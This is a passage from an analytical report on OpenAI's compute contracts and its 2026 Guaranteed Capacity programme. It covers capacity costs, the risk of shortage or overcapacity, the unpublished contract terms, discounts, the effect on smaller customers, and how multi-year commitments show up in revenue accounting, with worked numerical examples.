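The capacities in the table overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The Abilene site, for example, runs Nvidia chips in Oracle's cloud, so the same machines could count towards agreements with both suppliers.

The Oracle contract gives a rough price for capacity:

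$300 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 4.5 GW ≈ $13.3 billion per GW per year.

In 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10.5 billion per GW. At that ratio, OpenAI would earn less from the Oracle capacity than it would pay in rent. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so OpenAI may well earn more from each gigawatt. But it would have to earn about 27% more per gigawatt just to cover the rent, and it uses part of its capacity to train models, which brings in no revenue directly.

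Amazon's expansion looks much cheaper, at $6.25 billion per GW per year if the whole $100 billion pays for the Trainium capacity. But a gigawatt of Trainium chips may not do as much computing as a gigawatt of Nvidia chips, so the two prices aren't directly comparable.

### The $600 billion target

In February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, when it expected revenue of more than $280 billion. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, compared this with the company's earlier statement that it had committed more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. The new figure looks like a cut of more than half.

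OpenAI's planned computing capacity had barely changed, though. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in November 2025 that the $1.4 trillion was for 30 GW, and the target in the April memo was still 30 GW by 2030.

The two sums probably measure different things. At $1.4 trillion for 30 GW, each gigawatt costs about $47 billion, close to the $50 billion in the original Stargate plan, so the larger sum looks like the full cost of building and equipping the data centres. OpenAI's partners pay much of that cost first and recover it through years of rent, some of which OpenAI will pay after 2030. Tunguz values OpenAI's agreements at $1.15 trillion in total, but estimates that only about $650 billion of that falls due by the end of 2030. He describes his year-by-year breakdown as a guess, with a margin of error of 30% to 50%, so the closeness of his 2030 figure to $600 billion may be partly luck.

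Part of the larger total was also less firm. OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments on 31 March 2026, most of them for compute, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), which draws on The Information's review of the company's financial statements. The agreements with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave add up to about $710 billion. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the chip agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were still mostly plans rather than binding orders.

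The $600 billion total stops at 2030, so it leaves out what may be the most expensive years. If OpenAI's capacity grew by the same percentage every year, from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it would use the equivalent of 51 GW for one year over that period. The $600 billion would then work out to about $11.8 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, 30 GW would cost about $350 billion in 2031 alone, more than the revenue OpenAI forecast for 2030.

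Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation in which OpenAI projected spending to 2030 about 43% above the earlier target and 2030 revenue of $350 billion. The July figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

### Missed targets and a denial

On 27 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets earlier in the year after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses. ChatGPT had also failed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. According to Fortune (2026), it had about 900 million in February. The Journal's unnamed sources said Friar had told other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. The Journal and Quartz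 (2026) also reported that board members were examining the data centre deals more closely and had questioned Altman's push for more capacity while growth was slowing.

Altman and Friar denied that they disagreed about buying compute. "This is ridiculous," they told Reuters in a joint statement, adding that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". The part Reuters quoted includes no figures for revenue or users and doesn't cover whether OpenAI could pay for later contracts.

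Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 10% the day after the report. The technology analyst Gene Munster told Roytburg (2026) that the story was probably true but that people were reading too much into it.

OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities and burned about $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. At that rate, its reserves would last almost five years. But the Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year from 2027, and the reserves would cover about fifteen months of it. Friar's reported worry about future contracts is therefore consistent with OpenAI easily being able to pay its current bills.

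OpenAI launched Guaranteed Capacity three weeks after the Journal's report. A programme of this kind probably takes longer than that to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that the report led to the launch. Still, multi-year spending commitments from customers would help with the problem the Journal described.

### Too little capacity now, perhaps too much later

A provider can be short of machines and still have good reason to fear buying too many. Suppose it has 2 GW in 2026, its customers want 2.5 GW, and it expects demand to double every year, to 10 GW in 2028. New data centres take about two years to build, so in 2026 it signs five-year contracts for another 8 GW, starting in 2028. The rent is the Oracle price of $13.3 billion per GW per year, and all the other figures are assumptions.

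| Actual growth in demand | Demand in 2027 (capacity 2 GW) | Demand in 2028 (capacity 10 GW) | Rent on idle capacity in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 5 GW | 10 GW | $0 |
| 50% a year | 3.75 GW | 5.6 GW | $58 billion |
| 20% a year | 3 GW | 3.6 GW | $85 billion |

In 2027, the provider is short of capacity whichever growth rate is right, and the capacity it has ordered will arrive too late to help. It also can't yet tell whether it has ordered too much. Demand will exceed the new capacity in 2030 if it grows by 50% a year, but if it grows by 20%, the provider will still have idle machines when the contracts end.

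OpenAI has some ways to limit this risk. Friar wrote that the company commits money in stages as demand appears and negotiates contracts that leave room to switch suppliers and types of hardware. She also wrote that "at times, capacity leads usage" and at other times usage leads capacity. The abandoned Abilene expansion shows that OpenAI could change its plans, but it has less freedom with capacity it has already promised to buy.

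OpenAI's pay-as-you-go customers can leave whenever a competitor offers a better or cheaper model, but OpenAI must still pay for the computing capacity it has committed to buy. Anthropic had the same problem later in the year, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A customer's spending commitment transfers part of this risk to the customer, but only while the commitment lasts. A three-year commitment starting in May 2026 ends in May 2029, while OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs until about 2032.

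### Would the shortage last?

Altman had a commercial interest in forecasting a lasting shortage, because OpenAI was selling protection against shortages. He was also acting on the forecast. TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI still intended "to build as much compute as fast as we can".

In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accused unnamed competitors of "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly, and in February 2026 he said that some of them didn't seem to understand the risks they were taking. But Anthropic's own caution had left it short of computing capacity, and by May it was renting machines from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. This doesn't prove Amodei wrong about the risks, because his competitors could still be buying more capacity than they will need in 2029.

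The bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion in funding even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). HSBC's estimate and Altman's forecast could both be right, because customers might use every machine that OpenAI can provide and still pay less than those machines cost.

OpenAI would have idle machines only if demand grew more slowly than the new sites add capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the seven Stargate sites will together provide the computing power of 20 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit), as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share of that was equivalent to 2 to 3 million H100s, so the Stargate sites would add seven to ten times as much within about three years. OpenAI's use of compute would have to roughly double every year to fill them. Its use tripled in each of the previous two years, so doubling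 would be a marked slowdown, though from a much larger base.

Altman's forecast was well founded for 2026 and probably for 2027, because few of the new sites could open before then, delays would make the shortage longer, and customers did face shortages again in the autumn of 2026. The forecast is much less certain from late 2028, when five large Stargate sites are due to be complete. A three-year commitment signed in May 2026 would still have several months to run then, and the customer might be paying for guaranteed access to computing capacity that was no longer scarce.

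## 19 May 2026: the terms of Guaranteed Capacity

OpenAI announced Guaranteed Capacity, with terms of one to three years, on a web page of fewer than 300 words, most of them advertising. Anyone interested had to fill in an enquiry form or contact the sales team.

OpenAI did not say who was eligible. According to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI is turning compute access into a product with Guaranteed Capacity*, the form asked about cloud providers, expected growth, capacity needs over several years, data storage requirements and estimated monthly usage. A company still experimenting with its first AI product would struggle to answer most of these questions. TechRadar described the programme as meant for large applications and agents that need compute continuously, not for smaller companies that want to avoid an occasional outage. OpenAI published no minimum, so its sales staff probably decided who qualified.

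### What a commitment buys

OpenAI's main promise is "certainty of access to compute based on spend levels". It did not publish how much access a given level of spending secures. The form measured capacity in tokens per minute, while customers commit to a sum of money, and the conversion depends on the model. Suppose a customer commits $10 million a year and OpenAI spreads the guarantee evenly over the year at list price (both are assumptions):

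$10 million ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $19 a minute.

At $5 per million input tokens, the price given in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, $10 million a year buys about 3.8 million input tokens per minute. On GPT-5.4, which cost half as much, it buys 7.6 million. A guarantee in tokens would therefore have to name a model, while a guarantee in dollars would let the customer switch models. OpenAI wrote of "guaranteed spend allocations", which suggests that the guarantee is in dollars.

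The customer can spend the commitment on any of OpenAI's products, which protects it if it uses less of one than expected. If the company needs only $7 million worth of API usage, it can put the other $3 million towards Codex or ChatGPT, provided its staff have a use for them. But if the company planned from the start to spend $4 million on ChatGPT, OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether it would still get guaranteed API access worth $19 a minute or only the $11.40 that the remaining $6 million would buy.

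Customers can also move between model families. Scale Tier ties each unit to one version of one model, which is tolerable for 30 days but would be a serious drawback over three years. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest frontier model when Guaranteed Capacity launched, and by November it was selling GPT-6.2. OpenAI promised "flexibility to evolve" but did not promise to include every future model.

### The supported clouds

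The commitment also covers "supported cloud providers", which OpenAI did not name. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft that freed it to serve all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner, and new products would normally appear on Azure first.

The next day, Amazon began offering OpenAI's latest models and Codex on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). Google and Oracle offered only the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI had released publicly. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* listed them in early May, and Oracle had added them the previous November, according to Oracle's *Access OpenAI gpt-oss models in OCI Generative AI* (2025).

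| Cloud | OpenAI models on 19 May 2026 | Later announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Commercial models, with new products normally appearing there first | |
| Amazon Bedrock | Latest models and Codex, in limited preview | General availability of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex on 1 June |
| Oracle Cloud | gpt-oss only | Frontier models and Codex on 10 June, available "in the coming weeks" |
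| Google Cloud | gpt-oss only | Frontier models and Codex on 21 October |

On launch day, customers could get GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, from Azure or, if Amazon had admitted them to the preview, from Bedrock. Customers that ran everything on Google Cloud had to wait at least five months for OpenAI to announce its frontier models there.

Customers may also have spending commitments with cloud providers, which could conflict with a commitment to OpenAI. AWS lets customers count OpenAI usage towards their AWS commitments, and in June, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement for Oracle's customers. If a company has committed $10 million to OpenAI and has $10 million left to spend on its AWS commitment, using $10 million worth of OpenAI tokens on AWS's Bedrock would meet both commitments if the usage counts towards both. If it counts only towards the AWS commitment, the company would still have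 the full $10 million left to spend with OpenAI. OpenAI has not published which rule applies.

The price could differ too. When the models became generally available on Bedrock, Amazon charged the same standard rates as OpenAI, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). A customer with a discount from OpenAI would have to check whether it also applied to tokens bought through Amazon.

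### Shared capacity, not dedicated machines

The capacity that customers buy is very likely shared, though many press reports called it dedicated. TechRadar, for example, wrote of "up to three years of dedicated compute". The mistake was understandable, because OpenAI had used the word itself. Of the two copies of the launch page mentioned earlier, the one that offers "dedicated capacity" seems to be the older. Both come from a site that mirrors the technology forum Hacker News, where newer posts get higher numbers, and this copy has the lower number. OpenAI probably changed the wording to "shared capacity" within two days of the launch. The new wording also fits a commitment that customers can spend across several products and clouds.

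Sharing makes the guarantee cheaper for OpenAI to provide. Suppose it sells guarantees that add up to 10 billion TPM, and the customers together have never used more than 7 billion at once. OpenAI would need enough dedicated machines for all 10 billion, but with shared machines it could reserve enough for 8 billion, use the rest for something else, and pass on part of the saving as a discount. If the customers' combined usage jumped to 9 billion, OpenAI would have to take machines from other users or delay a ninth of the customers' guaranteed traffic.

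A customer can measure how many tokens its dedicated machines process. With shared capacity, it can't see what other customers have bought or when they are busy, so it has to trust that OpenAI hasn't sold too many guarantees.

OpenAI's own products also run on these machines. Altman said the company would keep enough capacity for ChatGPT and Codex, Quartz reported. On most days it can keep both this promise and the guarantee by making pay-as-you-go customers wait or postponing other work. But if demand for ChatGPT rose sharply while committed customers were using everything they had paid for, OpenAI would have to decide whom to serve first, and it has not said publicly what it would do.

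### What the discount depends on

OpenAI offered "discounts that increase based on annual commitment". This most naturally means that customers who commit more money per year get larger discounts, and TechRadar read it that way. Quartz reported instead that longer commitments brought larger discounts, and Curry (2026), in *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering*, also wrote of "discounts for longer terms".

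The two readings favour different customers. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that one company commits to $50 million of usage for a single year, another commits to $5 million a year for three years, and discounts range from 5% to 15%.

| Discount depends on | $50 million for one year | $5 million a year for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Annual amount | 15%, saving $7.5 million | 5%, saving $0.75 million |
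| Length of contract | 5%, saving $2.5 million | 15%, saving $2.25 million |

If the discount depends only on the annual commitment, signing for three years doesn't increase it. A customer could sign for one year and renew twice, and would be free to leave at each renewal. The only reason to sign for longer would be the risk that OpenAI had no capacity left to sell at renewal. The customer would still have a reason to buy all its tokens from OpenAI, because splitting its usage with Anthropic or Google would lower its annual commitment and therefore its discount.

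If the discount grows with the length of the commitment, it compensates the customer for the risk that prices fall or that another developer's model overtakes OpenAI's. Amazon's reserved servers were priced this way, with a larger discount for three years than for one.

The published terms support the first reading. Quartz attributed the second to the company but quoted no statement to that effect, and reporters may have assumed that OpenAI's discounts worked like those of cloud companies. OpenAI's sales staff may still have offered larger discounts for longer contracts, since a three-year promise is worth more to OpenAI than a one-year promise of the same annual amount.

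### A billion tokens per minute

Customers could request 1 billion tokens per minute or more on the enquiry form, as both Curry and TechRadar reported. At GPT-5.5's list price for input, using that much all year would cost

1,000 million tokens × 525,600 minutes × $5 per million ≈ $2.6 billion.

Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, so real traffic would cost more. With the lunch-ordering company's mix of twenty input tokens to one output token, the bill would be about $3.3 billion. The company would need to grow almost 1,200-fold for its midday peak to reach a billion tokens per minute.

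Most large customers would pay far less for this volume, because they use cheaper models for much of their work and pay reduced rates for cached text. OpenAI's API handled more than 15 billion tokens per minute at the end of March. At $5 per million tokens, that traffic would have earned OpenAI over $39 billion a year. But its total revenue was about $2 billion a month, with enterprise customers contributing around 40%, according to TechRadar. Even if all of that enterprise revenue came from API traffic, OpenAI earned only about $1.20 per million tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens per minute would cost roughly $640 million a year.

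Either way, one such customer would account for a fifteenth of OpenAI's API traffic in March. The option on the form doesn't show that anyone asked for that much capacity or that OpenAI could have supplied it to several customers at once.

OpenAI sold the capacity on a first-come, first-served basis until its current allocation ran out, and Altman said that it planned to offer more later. OpenAI did not publish the size of the allocation, as Curry noted, so buyers under pressure to sign before it ran out could not tell how large it was. Three customers at the top of the form's range could have taken all of a 3 billion TPM allocation, while 10 billion TPM could have handled two thirds of the API's March traffic.

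Curry was surprised that OpenAI would guarantee capacity when it was struggling to find enough itself. But Anthropic, which had reportedly overtaken OpenAI in enterprise sales, was even shorter of compute and probably couldn't match the offer, at least in May.

### The terms OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published much more detail about Scale Tier, although a Scale Tier customer could leave after 30 days.

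| Term | Scale Tier | Guaranteed Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Daily price per unit for each model | Discount rates not published |
| Minimum purchase | One unit for 30 days | One year; minimum spend not published |
| Uptime | 99.9% | Not published |
| Remedy for missed targets | Service credits for customers with enterprise agreements | Not published |
| Unused capacity | Customer pays for the whole unit | Treatment of a shortfall not published |

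maxrave.dev adds that OpenAI did not explain how the programme works alongside its other service tiers, or how far a customer could change its plans if its workload changed. The contracts presumably cover most of this. Large companies negotiate such agreements individually and keep them confidential, so one customer may have much better terms than another.

The most important gap in the terms is what happens if OpenAI cannot deliver. A request that OpenAI rejects does not count toward the commitment. Suppose a company commits $10 million and sends exactly that much work over the year, but OpenAI rejects 5% of it during busy periods. The company ends the year with $500,000 of its commitment unused. If the contract treats this like any other shortfall, the company pays for requests that OpenAI refused to serve. To avoid this, a buyer needs a clause that subtracts the value of rejected requests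 from the commitment or carries the unused money into the next year.

Even a full credit would cover only a small part of the damage. Suppose a customer of the lunch company needs five requests to place an order, and each uses two cents' worth of tokens. If the assistant fails and the customer goes elsewhere, the restaurant loses a sale of perhaps $15, while a full credit from OpenAI is ten cents. Sellers of computing services rarely accept liability for a customer's lost sales, so a business that can't risk losing orders still needs a second supplier, however good its guarantee.

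The definition of "access" matters as much as the remedy. A request that succeeds after 40 seconds might count as served under the contract, even though the person waiting would have given up. With Scale Tier, OpenAI promised a minimum speed for each model. Without a similar promise here, it could meet a guarantee of access by answering every request slowly when its machines were busy.

### An old practice in a new market

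Santosh Ahuja dismissed the programme in The Register as a repackaging of a decade-old cloud practice. The practice is older than that, since Amazon began selling one-year and three-year reservations in 2009. Guaranteed Capacity will be mostly familiar to companies that have bought servers this way.

But reservations can be worth paying for even when the idea isn't new. Amazon's customers saved money with them for many years after they were no longer a novelty. For buyers of OpenAI's models, a term of up to three years was new, and so was a single commitment that covered the API, ChatGPT and Codex.

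Guaranteed Capacity has a weakness compared with the cloud practice Ahuja had in mind, because customers commit to a sum of money for access that OpenAI has not defined in public. Cloud companies usually publish a price list. A customer who reserved a small server from Amazon in 2009, for example, knew its price, its size and what it would do.

### Could customers resell their tokens?

A customer with a large discount might resell its spare tokens for a profit. Suppose it pays 20% below list price (an assumed rate) and sells to smaller companies at 10% below. It earns ten cents on every dollar of usage at list price, and the smaller companies get a discount that they couldn't negotiate themselves. OpenAI loses revenue because companies that would have paid it list price now pay less, and the reseller keeps some of that money.

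In a shortage, guaranteed access could be worth more than the discount. In July 2026, OpenAI charged two and a half times its standard price for priority service on GPT-5.5. A company whose requests kept failing at peak hours might pay well above list price to use another customer's guaranteed capacity.

On the launch page, OpenAI neither allowed nor ruled out resale. The company has good reasons to forbid it in the contracts, since unrestricted resale would undermine its list price and make demand from committed customers harder to predict. Even Amazon, which runs a marketplace where customers can resell server reservations, caps sales at a level far too low for a serious trading business.

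However, it is hard to distinguish using tokens from reselling them. The lunch company charges restaurants for an assistant that consists largely of OpenAI's output, and OpenAI advertised Guaranteed Capacity for such "customer-facing applications". A software company that adds little to the model and charges by the token is close to reselling. A contract that bans resale therefore has to define how much a customer must add to the model for its product to be allowed.

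### Less for smaller companies?

When OpenAI guarantees some customers capacity at busy times, the others have to share what is left. maxrave.dev predicted that access to AI systems would become more stratified as a result, and that companies that depend on AI would buy capacity the way they buy other infrastructure.

The loss to smaller companies would depend on the size of the programme. Suppose OpenAI's API can process 15 billion TPM at midday and customers want 17 billion. Without guarantees, about 88% of each customer's requests get through. The table shows what happens if OpenAI serves committed customers in full and total demand stays the same.

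| Midday demand from committed customers | Demand from everyone else | Share of everyone else's requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 billion TPM | 88% |
| 6 billion TPM | 11 billion TPM | 82% |
| 10 billion TPM | 7 billion TPM | 71% |

In the last case, the share of rejected requests among uncommitted customers rises from 12% to 29%, even though OpenAI has the same number of machines. When there is enough capacity for everyone, the guarantees do not harm these customers.

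OpenAI could reply that commitments help it finance new data centres and so increase supply for everyone. This is plausible over three years but not over one, because the data centres that could open in 2026 were already under construction when the programme began. Smaller companies could get better service from OpenAI in other ways, by paying more per token for Priority processing or by buying a single Scale Tier unit of GPT-5.5 for $22,500 a month. But both options cost far more than list price, while large companies with commitments got assured capacity at a discount. The fear was therefore justified for periods of shortage, and the difference in price may have mattered to small companies as much as the difference in access.

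### Google's announcements on the same day

Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference, on 19 May. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google now processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly seven times the 480 trillion of a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). That is about 74 billion tokens per minute. The figure is not comparable with the 15 billion per minute that OpenAI reported for its API, because Google's total probably includes its own products, such as Search.

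Pichai also said that Google expected capital expenditure of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, "about six times" the $31 billion it spent in 2022, according to CRN's *Google CEO Explains 6 ‘Big’ AI And Gemini Launches* (2026). That range is 5.8 to 6.1 times the 2022 figure. In February, Fortune (2026) had already reported a plan to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, so the forecast had risen by only $5 billion.

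OpenAI's target of spending about $600 billion by 2030 averages $120 billion a year if it covers 2026 to 2030. Google was planning to spend about 50% more than that in 2026. Google will own what it builds, while OpenAI mostly rents, so the two sums pay for different things.

Google was also short of compute and, like OpenAI, had to divide it between paying customers and its own products and research. According to Curry, Pichai had said that Google's cloud division could earn much more if Google didn't keep part of its capacity for itself. Curry also cites reports that Google had begun to scrutinise how its employees used computing resources.

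Only this common problem connects the two sets of announcements. OpenAI did not mention Google on its launch page. At I/O, Google mentioned OpenAI only as one of several companies adopting SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated media, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). Google publishes the conference date well in advance, so OpenAI may have chosen the day to compete for attention, but there is no evidence that it did.

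## How multi-year customer commitments enter OpenAI's accounts and financing

OpenAI can plan its purchases of compute around a customer's spending commitment, show it to lenders and investors, and expect the customer to stay until the money is spent. If the customer pays in advance, OpenAI also gets cash it can use immediately. OpenAI has not published its payment terms, so it isn't clear how many customers pay in advance.

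### What a commitment is worth to OpenAI

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows why forecasting demand is valuable. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its other capacity. A provider that knows a year or two ahead how much its customers will buy needs fewer last-minute purchases.

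A commitment is also more reliable than a customer's estimate, because the customer loses money if it commits to too much. But the commitment only sets a minimum for the year, so OpenAI can't use it to predict how much more the customer will use or whether its requests will all arrive at the same time of day.

OpenAI also needs outside money. In March 2026, it closed a funding round with $122 billion in committed capital, and in July it was still projecting a cash burn of $278 billion, as Stan reports. On 8 June, twenty days after launching Guaranteed Capacity, it confidentially filed for a stock market listing, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. Investors tend to pay more for contracted revenue than for revenue from customers who can leave at any time.

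Lenders care about this too, because they charge for the risk that an AI company stops paying. Epoch AI describes how investors financed chips that Anthropic leases. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on the safer part of the debt if Anthropic defaulted. The largest block of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the part without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference. If contracts with reliable customers reduced OpenAI's interest rate by one percentage point on a $10 billion loan (both assumed figures), OpenAI would save $100 million a year.

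Finally, a commitment makes it expensive for a customer to switch providers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A company in that position with $5 million left on a commitment to its competitor would have to keep using the competitor's models or lose the money.

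### A $36 million contract in the accounts

Assume a customer commits to spend $36 million over three years, after any discount, and can't cancel. It uses the same amount every month, so OpenAI delivers $1 million worth of service a month. Under the first assumed payment schedule, the customer pays the full $36 million on the first day. Under the second, OpenAI bills the customer at the end of each month and is paid immediately.

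Four measures describe the contract:

- **Recognised revenue** is the value of the service OpenAI has delivered in a period.
- **Deferred revenue**, also called unearned revenue, is money OpenAI has received for service it hasn't delivered yet. It counts as a liability, because OpenAI still owes the customer that service.
- **Remaining performance obligations (RPO)** are all the contracted revenue that OpenAI has yet to recognise, whether or not the customer has paid.
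- **Annualised run rate** is one month's revenue times twelve in this example, but companies can choose their own formula.

| After the first month | Paid up front | Billed monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received | $36 million | $1 million |
| Recognised revenue | $1 million | $1 million |
| Deferred revenue | $35 million | $0 |
| RPO | $35 million | $35 million |
| Annualised run rate | $12 million | $12 million |

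Payment terms change only cash and deferred revenue. If the customer instead paid $12 million at the start of each year, deferred revenue after one month would be $11 million. RPO would still be $35 million: that $11 million plus the $24 million OpenAI had not yet billed.

Customers' usage varies from month to month, and it determines when OpenAI can recognise the revenue. If the customer used only $600,000 worth of capacity in the first month, OpenAI would recognise $600,000, the run rate would be $7.2 million, and RPO would be $35.4 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) describes the same effect of usage on revenue timing at Anthropic.

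RPO also depends on whether the customer can cancel. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's measure includes deferred revenue and amounts under non-cancellable contracts. If the customer in the monthly version could cancel without penalty on 30 days' notice, RPO would be about $1 million instead of $35 million. A lender would want to read the cancellation clause before giving much weight to a large commitment.

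Paying up front amounts to lending OpenAI money. At 8.5% interest, the rate on the unprotected part of Anthropic's chip debt, 36 monthly payments of $1 million are worth about $31.7 million on the first day. At 5.75%, they are worth $33 million, so a customer would need a further discount of roughly 8% to 12% to be as well off paying in advance. If OpenAI went bankrupt, a customer that had paid in advance would probably have to claim its unused balance alongside other creditors.

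OpenAI couldn't spend most of the $36 million on new data centres either. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 39% in the first quarter of 2026. At that margin, serving this customer would cost about $22 million. The true cost may be lower, because OpenAI's margin includes the cost of running ChatGPT for people who don't pay (PitchBook, 2026).

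Advance payments would have to be very large to replace OpenAI's other funding. To match its March funding round, OpenAI would need about 3,400 customers to pay $36 million each up front.

### When the customer doesn't use everything

Breakage is the accounting term for the part of a prepaid contract that the customer never uses. Under US accounting rules, a company that can reliably predict breakage recognises it as revenue in proportion to what the customer uses. Otherwise, the company waits until the customer is very unlikely to use the rest, usually at the end of the contract.

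Suppose the customer uses only $27 million of its $36 million, at a steady $750,000 a month, and loses the rest at the end of the third year. If OpenAI predicted this from the start, it would recognise $1.33 for every dollar of usage, or $1 million a month. If it couldn't predict it, it would recognise $750,000 a month for 35 months and then

$750,000 + $9 million = $9.75 million

in the last month. Total revenue is $36 million either way. But annualising the last month under the second method gives a run rate of $117 million, for a customer that uses $9 million worth of service a year.

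OpenAI probably has to use the second method at first, because it has no history of how much customers leave unused in this programme. If the contract sets a separate annual minimum of $12 million, the jump comes in three annual steps of $3 million. If the customer can carry its balance into a new contract, OpenAI can't yet recognise the unused amount as revenue.

The shortfall is also harder to collect when OpenAI bills only for usage. OpenAI then has to invoice the customer $9 million for tokens the customer never used, probably while trying to persuade it to renew. A large customer might well get part of that bill waived or moved into the next contract.

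### Zitron's charge and Quinn's reply

Ed Zitron, a journalist very critical of the AI industry's finances, claimed that prepayments would inflate OpenAI's annualised revenue. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, replied that Amazon records such payments as unearned revenue.

Quinn's reply is correct for recognised revenue. In the example above, OpenAI receives $36 million on the first day but recognises only $1 million in the first month. An auditor who found the other $35 million in that month's revenue would make OpenAI correct the figure.

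But Zitron's charge was about annualised revenue, which isn't part of the audited accounts. A company decides for itself which sales to include and which period to multiply. If OpenAI annualised the customer's payment instead of its usage, the result would be 36 times too high:

$36 million × 12 = $432 million, instead of $1 million × 12 = $12 million.

Even if miscounted this way, one such contract would add less than 1% to OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was approaching $50 billion at the end of September 2026. OpenAI would have to sign and miscount about a dozen of them in a single month to inflate the total by 10%.

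No public evidence shows that OpenAI counts prepayments this way, and some suggests that it doesn't. When OpenAI announced annual recurring revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, it left out licensing income from Microsoft and "large one-time deals", according to a news report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably leave out a three-year prepayment too, but it could have changed the definition since then.

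Later revenue is another check on the run rate, because it would fall short if the run rate were inflated. OpenAI's run rate was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and its revenue in the next quarter was $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion a year. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts the run rate at $40 billion in July 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If the September figure was sound, fourth-quarter revenue should be at least $12 billion or so. This check would detect a large distortion, but not a few miscounted contracts.

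The same figures fit better if OpenAI annualised the last week or two of each period than if it multiplied a month's revenue by twelve. Under the monthly formula, July would have brought in $3.3 billion and September almost $4.2 billion, leaving only $2.5 billion of the quarter's revenue for August. Sales at a fast-growing company are unlikely to have dropped by a quarter in August and then risen by two thirds in September. A shorter period makes a run rate more sensitive to single payments. If OpenAI annualised one week, wrongly counting a $36 million prepayment would add almost $1.9 billion to the run rate.

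Zitron was right that annualised revenue can mislead. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of 8 October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A figure of about $70 billion had been circulating a few weeks earlier. Investors had reached that figure by raising OpenAI's number to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales through cloud partners. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which both rent computing capacity to OpenAI, fell 6% and 8% respectively on the day of the report, though other news could have contributed.

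The $20 billion difference was unrelated to prepayments, but it means that a Guaranteed Capacity customer's effect on OpenAI's run rate could depend on where the customer buys tokens, since those bought through Amazon might not count.

Even an accurate run rate can be far above a company's annual revenue when sales are growing quickly, as they were at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. TechSpot reports, from documents Zitron himself obtained, that OpenAI's revenue for the year was $13.07 billion, but its monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by December. Anthropic's revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, and its run rate at the end of the year was $9 billion.

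### Short customer contracts and long supply contracts

OpenAI's supply contracts are much longer than its customers' commitments. Those whose length Tunguz could establish or estimate in late 2025 averaged 5.7 years. A one-year customer contract signed in May 2026 ends in May 2027, the year OpenAI's payments to Oracle begin. PitchBook puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, so most of this spending comes after such a contract has ended.

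OpenAI therefore has to persuade customers to renew, probably several times, before its own obligations end. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI retains 88% of its enterprise business. The table assumes that customers sign contracts worth $100 million a year in May 2026 and renew 88% of this value each time a contract expires.

| Year starting in May | One-year contracts | Three-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
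| 2026 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2027 | $88 million | $100 million |
| 2028 | $77 million | $100 million |
| 2029 | $68 million | $88 million |
| 2030 | $60 million | $88 million |
| 2031 | $53 million | $88 million |

The three-year contracts look safer partly because customers have fewer chances to leave. But the renewal rate after three years might be below 88%, because competitors would have had more time to catch up.

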